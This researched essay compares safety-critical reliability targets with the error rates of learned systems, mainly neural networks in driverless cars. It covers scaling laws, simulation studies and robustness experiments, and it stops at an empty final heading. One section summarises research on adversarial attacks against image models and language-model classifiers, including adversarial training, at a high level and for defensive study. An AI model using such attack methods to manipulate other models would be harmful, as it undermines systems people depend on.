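# Compute, scaling and the reliability of learned systems in safety-critical use

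## How safety-critical engineering measures reliability, and where learned components differ

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines. Engineers have traditionally built these systems from parts that follow explicit rules, but they are now adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most learned components of current interest are deep neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm alters these parameters step by step to reduce the program's errors on a large set of examples.

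Deep networks have improved quickly as computing power has grown. They cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labeled by object, from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Many people expect reliability to improve in the same way. Whether it does depends partly on how engineers measure reliability, which is different from how ImageNet measures performance.

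### Hazards, failures and risk

A hazard is a condition in which harm can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that moves too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians, even though most of the time nobody is in the way. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle on a level they will tolerate, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. Commercial aviation shows how low the level can be. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. According to the National Academies committee, this is equivalent to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

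A failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, per mile or per demand (an occasion when the system has to act), and it must be stated with its unit. An error rate, the usual measure in machine learning, is the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong. Converting an error rate into a failure rate requires knowing how often the system meets such inputs in use and how often a wrong answer leads to a dangerous failure.

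Engineers also separate failures by cause. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment, as when a relay sticks or a memory chip loses a bit. A systematic failure comes from the design or the training, so it recurs whenever the same condition arises. Installing an identical spare fixes a stuck relay, but it doesn't help with a program that crashes every 29 February or a neural network that misclassifies an overturned lorry as open sky. The mistakes of learned components are mostly systematic. A trained network that gets an image wrong will give the same wrong answer when it is shown that image again. The mistakes look random only because difficult images appear at unpredictable times, so any failure rate for the component depends on where and when people use it.

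Making a component more reliable does not always make a system safer. *Safety* gives the example, from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes the system safer even with thinner, less reliable walls. Engineers can likewise build a safe system around a component that sometimes fails, provided that something else limits the damage.

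The operational domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, patients) in which a system should work. A driving system's domain might be freeways in daylight and good weather. Within that domain, engineers use verification to establish that the system meets its specification, and validation to establish that it is right for its use. A brake controller that applies exactly the force in its requirements document passes verification, but it fails validation if the document doesn't account for ice.

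### One in a billion, and other targets

The best-known reliability figure in safety-critical engineering comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, limits how often a failure condition may occur according to its severity. Major conditions, which significantly reduce safety margins, may occur at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and on the order of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, for catastrophic conditions, which cause multiple fatalities and usually the loss of the airplane. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a catastrophic condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would be expected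 to occur 0.09 times over the life of the whole fleet.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole airplane. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the airplane's systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Later they assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

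The FAA attaches conditions to the 10⁻⁹ figure that people outside aviation often leave out. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is, so a part that met 10⁻⁹ on its own would still need another safeguard. The probabilities apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, the agency relies instead on development assurance, in which engineers write down requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The FAA calls such a mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Machine learning researchers use "error" for any wrong output, which causes confusion when the two professions work together.

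Industrial control uses a related scheme, the international standard IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The unit used to measure reliability depends on how the function works.

| Level | Rarely needed function: probability of failing on demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
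| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column covers functions with at most one demand a year. At SIL 4, such a function may fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 demands, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes the right-hand column as equivalent to a hazard rate. The choice of column depends on how often the function has to act, not on how long the electronics run. An airbag controller, for example, runs whenever the car is on, but most airbags never have to fire.

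ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, grades functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and sets numerical failure targets only for hardware faults. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing has broken but the system encounters a situation beyond its abilities, such as when a neural network fails to recognise an unusual vehicle in a camera image.

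### Why learned components fit badly

These methods assume that someone can write down what a part should do. This is easy for a pressure valve, but nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels what a network must do to find pedestrians in a camera image, so the training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies committee notes that such a specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect data for every combination of sensor inputs. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples. The network can also learn something from the examples that nobody intended. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. If its test photographs had the same pattern, the system could have passed every test and still been unsuitable for its intended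 use.

A second difficulty is that reviewers cannot trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back again, as they can with conventional software. No line in a network corresponds to "stop for a person on a bicycle", because the network's parameters jointly determine its output. The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to inspect the inside of a large network for gaps and errors, so engineers rely on testing instead.

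Test accuracy is an average, so it can hide failures in the rare events that safety engineers spend much of their time on. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 street images and ten of them show a person in a wheelchair. A network that misses all ten and gets everything else right scores 99.9 percent. Training also favours common cases, because an algorithm that minimises the average error gains more from them than from rare ones. One of the National Academies committee's main findings is that current components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

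Even a good average holds only for inputs like those in the test, and inputs change over time. The National Academies committee reports that networks that read medical scans lose accuracy on machines from another manufacturer or on patients at another hospital. It also describes a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily outflew such drones after a small change to the racetrack. A designer can try to confine a system to its operational domain, but the component that checks for fog or failing light may itself be learned and make errors.

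Both established ways of gaining confidence in a system are hard to apply to a trained network. Probability targets were designed for random failures, but a network's mistakes are mostly systematic. Development assurance addresses systematic failures, but it starts from written requirements, which the network lacks. That leaves benchmark accuracy as the available measure, and it is tempting to compare it with the 10⁻⁹ target.

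### Testing the comparison of 97 percent with one in a billion

The National Academies committee wrote that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 percent accuracy. It concluded that the disparity "cannot be bridged by existing ML methods alone". The committee wanted engineers to design systems that reach the required rate even though the learned part cannot, rather than keep machine learning out of them. For instance, radar could check the camera, or a component could report its own uncertainty reliably enough for the system to act on it.

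The 97.0 percent figure needs correcting. *EfficientNet*, a 2019 paper by the Google researchers Tan and Le, reports it as the "top-5" score of their largest network, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counts, the score is 84.3 percent, so the error rate is 15.7 percent rather than 3 percent. The stricter score is usually more relevant to driving, because a car has to act on one answer. The result was also six years old when the study came out. Elsewhere in the study, the National Academies committee states the gap as 95 percent against 99.99999999 percent, which has one nine too many for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

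None of that would change the conclusion, since a factor of five hardly matters in a gap of a factor of millions. The difference in units matters more, because an ImageNet error rate is per image, while the 10⁻⁹ figure is per hour of operation in both aviation and the continuous-use column for SIL 4. The committee's summary gives the figure without a unit. The ImageNet error rate also doesn't account for the severity of mistakes, so confusing two breeds of dog counts the same as mistaking a lorry for a cloud.

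The choice of unit can change whether an error rate looks acceptable. Suppose a learned fire detector misses 3 percent of fires in a warehouse that has less than one fire a year. Its probability of failure on demand is 3 × 10⁻², which is within the band for SIL 1. Certification would require much more than that number, and the owner might reasonably want a better detector, but a 3 percent error rate can be plausible for some safety functions. The same rate per image would look much worse in a car's camera, which produces many images every second.

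### From wrong frames to dangerous hours

To compare a per-image figure with a per-hour target, one has to convert it, and the conversion needs facts that no accuracy score contains. Take a car whose camera feeds a network *f* frames per second. Let *e* be the share of frames the network gets wrong, *L* the average number of consecutive frames that an error lasts, and *s* the share of these episodes that create a hazard because the error concerns something in the car's path and nothing else catches it. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the hazard rate is

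H = 3,600 × *f* × *e* × *s* ÷ *L* per hour.

The values below are illustrative. At 10 frames per second, the network processes 36,000 frames an hour. With an error rate of 3 percent, it gets 1,080 of them wrong. If an error lasts 20 frames on average, or two seconds, that makes 54 episodes an hour. Most will be harmless, such as a misread shop sign or a parked van labelled as a lorry. Suppose only one episode in 10,000 creates a hazard. The rate is then 0.0054 hazards per hour, or one in about 185 hours of driving, which is more than five million times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To meet that target with everything else unchanged, the network could get only about 5.6 frames in a billion wrong. A car need not meet an aviation target, but the rate would still be more than 50,000 times higher than a target 100 times looser.

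Changing one of these assumptions overturns the committee's instinct, which otherwise looks sound. Suppose that errors in successive frames are independent, like coin tosses, and that the car gets into danger only when ten frames in a row are wrong, which is one second of driving. With a 3 percent error rate per frame, the chance of ten wrong in a row is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Over the 36,000 frames in an hour, that comes to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, some fifty times better than the target even before allowing for harmless errors.

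Real errors are unlikely to be independent in this way. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and whatever caused the network's error in one (glare, an odd posture, a bicycle with shopping bags on the handlebars) is still there in the next. Errors that persist for this reason are systematic failures. Persistence also affects *s*. Longer errors mean fewer episodes, but each episode leaves the rest of the car less time to recover, so a larger share of them will matter.

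An error can also change form as it unfolds. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies committee's account of the accident investigation, the perception system kept switching its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Counting the misclassified frames would not have shown how the rest of the car would respond to a label that kept changing. A hazard rate depends on the whole system and its surroundings, and the network's error rate is only one factor in it.

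More computing power acts most directly on that one ingredient. In a single family of networks described by Tan and Le, the largest model uses about 95 times as much computation per image as the smallest, and its best guess is wrong 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the smallest. This reduces the error rate by roughly a third, whereas the first set of assumptions above called for reducing it by a factor of several million. Later networks and larger training runs may have done better, and a bigger network might also make shorter or less dangerous errors, which ImageNet scores would not measure. Two questions therefore remain open: what evidence would justify trusting a learned component whose failure can kill, and whether more compute supplies that evidence.

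## What scaling laws predict about error rates

Much of the confidence that more computing power will make learned systems more reliable rests on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's average loss or error to its size, its training data or the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found such a curve for language models that held over a ten-million-fold range, and others soon found similar curves for images, video and mathematical problems. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* and apply the method to driving at Waymo, the driverless-car company. The curves are regular enough that one can ask what they imply for a component that must almost never fail.

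### How a scaling law works

The usual form is

loss = floor + *k* × *C*⁻ᵃ

where *C* is the training compute, *k* is a constant and the exponent *a* sets how fast the loss falls. If *a* is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the part of the loss that lies above the floor. The next halving takes another factor of ten.

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. Waymo's model takes in five seconds of traffic and assigns probabilities to the ways that nearby road users might move over the next eleven seconds. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, averaged over all its predictions. If the model gave the movement that occurred a probability of 50 percent, the loss for that prediction is 0.69, and if it gave 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. The loss differs from an error rate because it can fall when the model only becomes more confident about movements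 it already predicted correctly.

To fit the curve, researchers train many models of different sizes at several compute budgets. The same budget can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many, and a size in between gives the lowest loss. Researchers draw the curve through the lowest loss at each budget. Waymo's team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven budgets spanning slightly more than a factor of 100. A scaling law without a floor is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Waymo's results deviated from a straight line, and a curve with a floor fitted them much better.

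The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Part of it can come from real uncertainty. Suppose that one in ten pedestrians waiting at a certain kerb steps out, and that nothing visible distinguishes those who do from the others. A perfect forecaster would give each of them a 10 percent chance of stepping out and would still have an average loss of about 0.33. A car using these forecasts could still drive safely by slowing down at that kerb every time, so a floor on the loss doesn't necessarily imply a floor on the number of accidents.

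The rest of the floor may come from the experimental setup. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether their model's error was close to the limit set by the inherent unpredictability of traffic. They mainly suspected that the floor came from the limited size of their dataset, the overlap between training examples and the simplified description of each scene that the model received. A developer can change all of these, so another study may find a different floor.

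Like test accuracy, a scaling law describes an average. Suppose a person lying in the road appears in one of every 100,000 examples, and the model's loss on those examples is 10. If a better model cuts that loss to 1, the average falls by only 0.00009, too little to notice on the graph. The model could also get worse at this situation while the curve kept falling. Waymo's team acknowledges that uneventful driving, such as going straight ahead, dominates its data. It also found that the loss fell at different rates for different road users, and faster for its own car than for other vehicles, so the average curve doesn't show how quickly any particular kind of case improves.

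### The cost of one more nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A component that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and each further nine means cutting the error rate tenfold. Suppose, optimistically, that the error rate itself follows a scaling law with exponent *a* and that its floor is zero. Each additional nine then requires 10^(1/*a*) times as much compute. The exponents below are illustrative.

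| Exponent *a* | Compute for one more nine | Time for one more nine | Time to cut errors 5.4 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | about 3 years | about 19 years |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times | about 5 years | about 32 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | about 14 years | about 96 years |

The times assume that compute grows fivefold each year, the rate for the most compute-intensive models in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year. The last column is for the improvement that the imaginary car's camera network needed to meet the aviation target.

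The last column is not a forecast, because it assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Even with an exponent of 0.5, the car would need a network trained with almost 30 trillion times as much compute. That would take about two decades at this rate, and such growth is unlikely to last that long. Fivefold growth may not even describe the models that people use. Epoch AI pointed out that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than 50 times. They still performed better than GPT-4, largely because developers had found more productive ways to train a model after its initial phase. Scaling laws leave out this kind of progress because they assume a fixed training method.

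A floor can matter more than the exponent. If the error rate is 3 percent, one percentage point of that is floor, and *a* is 0.3, halving the error rate takes about 100 times the compute, compared with ten times if there were no floor. A tenfold reduction, to 0.3 percent, would be below the floor, so no amount of compute could achieve it without a change in the data or the design.

### Whether the driving improves with the loss

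Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the path a model predicts with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each of its actions changes the situation it faces next. A small steering error has little effect in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test it can lead to larger errors until the car leaves the road.

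Waymo's study used about 447,000 hours of human driving as training data. As compute (*C*) grew, the best model size rose as *C* to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C* to the power 0.44, so ten times the compute called for a model about four times as large and nearly three times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, which is useful in a car because its onboard computer has to respond quickly.

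For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly retrained the models to follow a route and ran them through 30-second simulated scenarios. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve that again had a floor.

Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their compute budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for either kind of driving test. Waymo made stronger claims in its announcement, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025). It presented the result as the first sign that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, and told developers that they could "begin to know with certainty" that better data and models would deliver better performance. But the team ran the experiment in simulation, on scenarios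 selected for interest and variety, and counted overcautious driving as a failure along with crashes. The results are good evidence that scale helps planning, but they don't provide a crash rate per mile.

The team also tried using more compute when the model runs. Sampling more possible futures from a small model, up to 1,024, made it competitive with a larger one. Each model's gains eventually shrank, and past a certain point a larger model performed better with the same compute.

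Two other developers got less encouraging results in closed-loop tests. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple NVIDIA model to turn camera images directly into a path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the predicted position was from the true one after three seconds. With more data, this error fell with an exponent of about 0.4 towards a floor at 54 percent of the error of the model trained on 16 hours. By their fitted curve, unlimited data would reduce the error of the model trained on 8,192 hours by less than 7 percent. They estimated that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3 percent would take 29,000 and 5 percent would take 273,000.

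That floor was partly due to the model. When the researchers replaced its image-processing network with one about twice as large, the model matched the earlier result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. But in closed-loop tests on two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the drivable area stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. Enlarging the planning component or altering the training images did not help.

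Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to training the model to imitate competent drivers. These drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. More recordings of competent driving do not solve this problem, although examples of recoveries might. The researchers also say that the difference between real and simulated images may have contributed.

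*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study done with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used up to 4 million driving clips, or about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold would take roughly 200,000 times as much data, or about 6 billion hours of driving. The closed-loop test showed no power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but gains in safety slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. This test covered only 100 scenarios, and its conditions did not fully match those of the open-loop test.

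Waymo's team suggests that earlier studies found a mismatch between the two kinds of test because they compared models with different designs, whereas its own study changed only the scale. That may explain some of the older results, but Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while adding data, and still hit a plateau. Other differences seem more important. Waymo's model worked from a clean list of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated camera images. Waymo also had more than 50 times as much driving data, and its simulated car chose among 128 candidate paths at every step.

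A more recent study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), supports Waymo's side of the disagreement. It fitted power laws relating the amount of training data to how often simulated cars reached their goals and how often they collided, and the fit was close for most kinds of manoeuvre. Reversing was an exception because the simulations contained so few cases of it that the results varied widely. There were no reversing collisions once the training set passed 5,000 scenes, but a count of zero from a few cases is compatible with quite a high failure rate. Zero also cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the graph omits the results that safety engineers would most like to see.

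### The argument over scale

People who expect scale to bring reliability can point to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that benefit from more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Developers of end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, make a similar case. Conventional driving software divides perception, prediction and planning into separate modules, and Naumann and colleagues describe how information gets lost between them and errors compound. A single network avoids the hand-overs, and its developers can hope to improve all of it at once by adding data and compute.

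On this view, a model can learn to handle rare situations if it has enough data. A large fleet regularly meets situations that one driver meets once in a lifetime, and its recordings of other road users provide more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of watching other road users taught their model as much about driving its own car as two to three miles of demonstration by a human driver, although all the recordings came from Waymo's own vehicles. Zheng and colleagues report that, as the data grew, their models began to combine things they had learned separately and could plan for new scenarios. The scaling exponents may also improve. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) presents evidence that additional data helps more when a driving model also learns to predict how the scene will develop.

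The critics accept that average performance improves. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the US think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that benchmark scores have risen without a matching rise in real-world reliability. He asks for a performance guarantee, meaning that a system is accurate enough for its intended use and always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks complex learned models offer no such guarantee and wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years combining them with systems that follow explicit rules.

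Carchidi draws on Mary Cummings, a defence analyst who opposes any use of generative AI to control weapons. By his account, she finds generative models too inaccurate and too inconsistent for safety-critical use because they lack the kind of reasoning needed in very uncertain conditions. She also objects to how quickly they reached the market. Military drones had 30 years of sustained research and development, whereas generative AI largely skipped the stage at which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic settings and learn from its early failures.

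The complaint about inconsistency is the weaker part of this case. Language models often vary their answers because developers have them choose among likely words at random, and developers can remove most of that variation. Consistency also doesn't make a system safe, since a driving network can make the same dangerous mistake every time. The complaint about accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is harder to answer, because average loss can fall without any improvement in those conditions. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models handle them better.

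Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, falls between the two camps. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team had gained two or three nines while he was at Tesla, but he wasn't sure of the number and didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else.

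Karpathy's rule is compatible with a scaling law that has no floor. Under such a law, each nine multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so if compute also grows by a constant factor each year, each nine takes the same number of years. The work per nine is constant only when measured in years, because the last nine uses vastly more compute than the first. His estimate of roughly two years per nine is shorter than any in the table above, but it reflects everything that a large engineering team did, including collecting data and fixing particular faults.

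### Whether the world runs out of surprises

Most of this disagreement is about whether there is a limited number of kinds of rare case, which training could eventually cover, or whether the world keeps producing new ones. An invented example shows how much the answer matters. If there are a million kinds of rare situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. A training set of 5.6 million miles, the size of Waymo's, would contain only about 5 percent of the kinds. With 100 million miles of data, it would contain 63 percent, and the car would meet an unfamiliar kind about every 270 miles. With a billion miles, the car would meet one about every 2.2 million miles.

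Suppose that 1 percent of the kinds have appeared since the developer collected the data, perhaps because of a new type of scooter or an unusual layout of roadworks. The car will meet one of these every 10,000 miles, however large the training set is. This is a floor like the one in a scaling law, but it comes from change in the world. The developer can lower it by collecting fresh data often. Using more compute to train a larger model on the old data will lower it only if the model also becomes better at handling things it has never seen.

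The example is too simple in two ways. Real situations differ greatly in frequency, so the rarest would remain unfamiliar long after the common ones had become routine. A car may also handle an unfamiliar situation well. Patel suggested to Karpathy that today's large models have enough general understanding to respond sensibly to, say, a person waving at traffic, without training on that exact scene. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this understanding comes without extra work and said that the models still have many gaps.

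Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of lane change and merge that their model handled badly and gave it more examples of them, while keeping the total amount of training data constant. Doubling the examples cut the error in those situations by 10 to 17 percent, and quadrupling them cut it by 23 to 33 percent. By their scaling law, quadrupling the entire dataset would cut the average error by about 23 percent. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen clips therefore cut the error in these situations by at least as much as millions of unselected clips would cut the average error. The method only works for problems that developers have already identified.

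A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a new situation. Carchidi describes how a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on when they reached traffic signals that had gone dark. The company suspended service for the day, and the remote staff who assist the cars seem to have been overwhelmed. A single dead signal is nothing new, but many at once, with many cars needing remote help at the same time, created a different problem that would be hard to find in recordings of individual cars. Believers in scale can point out that Waymo now has the data from that day, though critics can reply that the next citywide disruption will be different.

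Developers could help settle this by sorting each year's serious failures according to whether the training data already contained that kind of situation. If most of the failures involve situations already in the data, more data and larger models have a good chance of reducing them. If the share involving new kinds of situations stays high as the dataset grows, the critics are right about the floor.

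### What the driverless-car forecasts got wrong

Driverless cars have already challenged many people's expectations about how progress leads to reliability. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. When Karpathy and Patel spoke in October 2025, Tesla had only recently launched its robotaxi service, and Patel noted that each car still had a human supervisor inside. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver, but Karpathy still described self-driving as "nowhere near done". He meant that it had not reached the scale at which people no longer need a licence, and he thought Waymo's fleet was small because the cars were not yet economical. He also believed that remote staff were more involved than passengers might expect, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

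Part of the trouble is that percentages make later improvements look small. A system that goes from failing every time to succeeding 90% of the time has gained 90 percentage points. Reaching 99% adds nine points and reaching 99.9% adds only 0.9, even if each step takes as much work as the last. Someone who watches a smooth demonstration thinks the product is nearly finished, although an engineer counting nines would say that most of the work lies ahead.

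Researchers who fit curves can also be too optimistic, even when they extrapolate only a little. Naumann and colleagues used results from up to 2,048 hours of driving to predict how much data the model would need to reach the accuracy it eventually achieved with 8,192 hours, and their estimate was 4,793 hours. Of their eight such predictions, covering different manoeuvres and amounts of data, seven were too low. They were extrapolating by a factor of two or four from clean measurements of an average error. Predicting when a car will need no supervision means extrapolating much further, and to rare failures that hardly affect the average.

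Karpathy drew a similar lesson from radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Computer vision did become very good at reading images, but the profession kept growing because the job also involves working with patients and many other tasks.

The missed dates are weaker evidence about scaling. Musk did not derive his dates from a scaling law, and people remember failed predictions more readily than cautious ones. Driverless cars now carry passengers on public roads, which many sceptics had doubted would happen, though how often they crash has to be judged from road data. The missed dates are better evidence of how the forecasters reasoned. They saw ordinary driving improve rapidly and assumed that the rare cases would take about as long.

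## Experiments on whether larger models are more reliable

To test whether larger models handle unusual inputs better, researchers need models to fail often enough that they can count the failures. They distort photographs, tamper with text, give a model the same task several times, or set it tasks that would take a person hours. Larger models usually do better on these tests, but a small amount of training on the right kind of problem often helps more than a large increase in size.

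### Distorted photographs

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing image models on six kinds of distortion. Some changed a photograph's colours or brightness, some laid a pattern of shapes over it, and some swapped it for an artistic rendering of the same kind of object. For each model, the researchers measured the share of images it had first classified correctly but got wrong after the distortion. They call this the attack success rate, since "attack" is the field's usual word for a deliberately altered input. The attacks used no knowledge of a model's inner workings, and some resemble things that happen to a camera by accident.

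The average rate fell as models grew, roughly along the line

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

with the rate in percent. Ten times as many parameters therefore removes about 13 percentage points. The line gives 34 percent for a model with 100 million parameters and 21 percent for one with a billion.

The line can't stay straight for long. The largest model in the study had 2.9 billion parameters, and the line reaches zero at about 35 billion and an impossible −6 percent at 100 billion. A safety engineer would want to know how it bends. The rate might level off at 5 percent, or it might keep falling by a constant factor with each increase in size, but tests on these 36 models cannot show which.

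The fit also compares models that different developers built in different ways, and the larger ones tended to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the parameters was associated with a rate 12.5 points lower, and ten times the data with a rate only half a point lower. But the model with the lowest rate, 10.3 percent, had 1.1 billion parameters, and the line predicts about 20 percent for that size. Its developers had trained it on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. The researchers conclude that data quality, architecture and the training objective matter more than raw scale.

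They also retrained a small model, with 26 million parameters, on photographs covered by geometric patterns. The original version performed poorly with even the faintest pattern, but the retrained one did almost as well as six human volunteers. It also performed well with patterns of other shapes and at other angles, but not with patterns in new colours. The volunteers stayed above 93 percent accuracy throughout. Under the strongest pattern, the best models still misidentified about 13 percent of the images that people could identify.

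In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training, which means retraining on altered examples. They used CIFAR-10, a simple image benchmark, and much stronger attacks, designed with full access to the network. According to Zimmerli, robustness rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90 percent accuracy, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. That part of the limit came from the test, since a model shouldn't be expected to recognise an object that people can't. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues, including Bartoldson, take the 2024 study to suggest that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a different approach.

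### Language models under attack

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because some developers release the same design in many sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested two such families, Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 14 billion. The researchers trained the models to classify text, such as telling spam from ordinary email, and then attacked them by adding a short string of characters to each message. Their strongest attack used the model's internal calculations to choose a string that would change its answer.

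Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that asked whether the first word of a message was longer than the second. Accuracy on unaltered messages was a poor predictor of these results. Before the attack, the smallest Pythia model correctly classified at least 98 percent of the spam test messages, and the largest 99 percent.

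Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version of the model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and retrained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

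Larger models were also better at applying what they had learned to a slightly different attack. After training on attack strings placed at the end of a message, they kept most of their resistance when the string appeared 90 percent of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. These results bear on the argument over whether large models can handle situations they have never seen, since the larger models generalised further than the smaller ones, but only to an attack close to the one they had trained on.

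Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. For every model size they tested, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That projection is uncertain because they tested mostly classifiers and only one kind of defence.

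An arms race like this matters for a system that someone might want to sabotage, but fog and worn road markings don't become more likely to fool a camera as computers get cheaper. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause trouble, while an ordinary user meets them only by chance. The attacks do show that dangerous inputs exist close to harmless ones, even for models with excellent test scores.

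### Spending more compute on each answer

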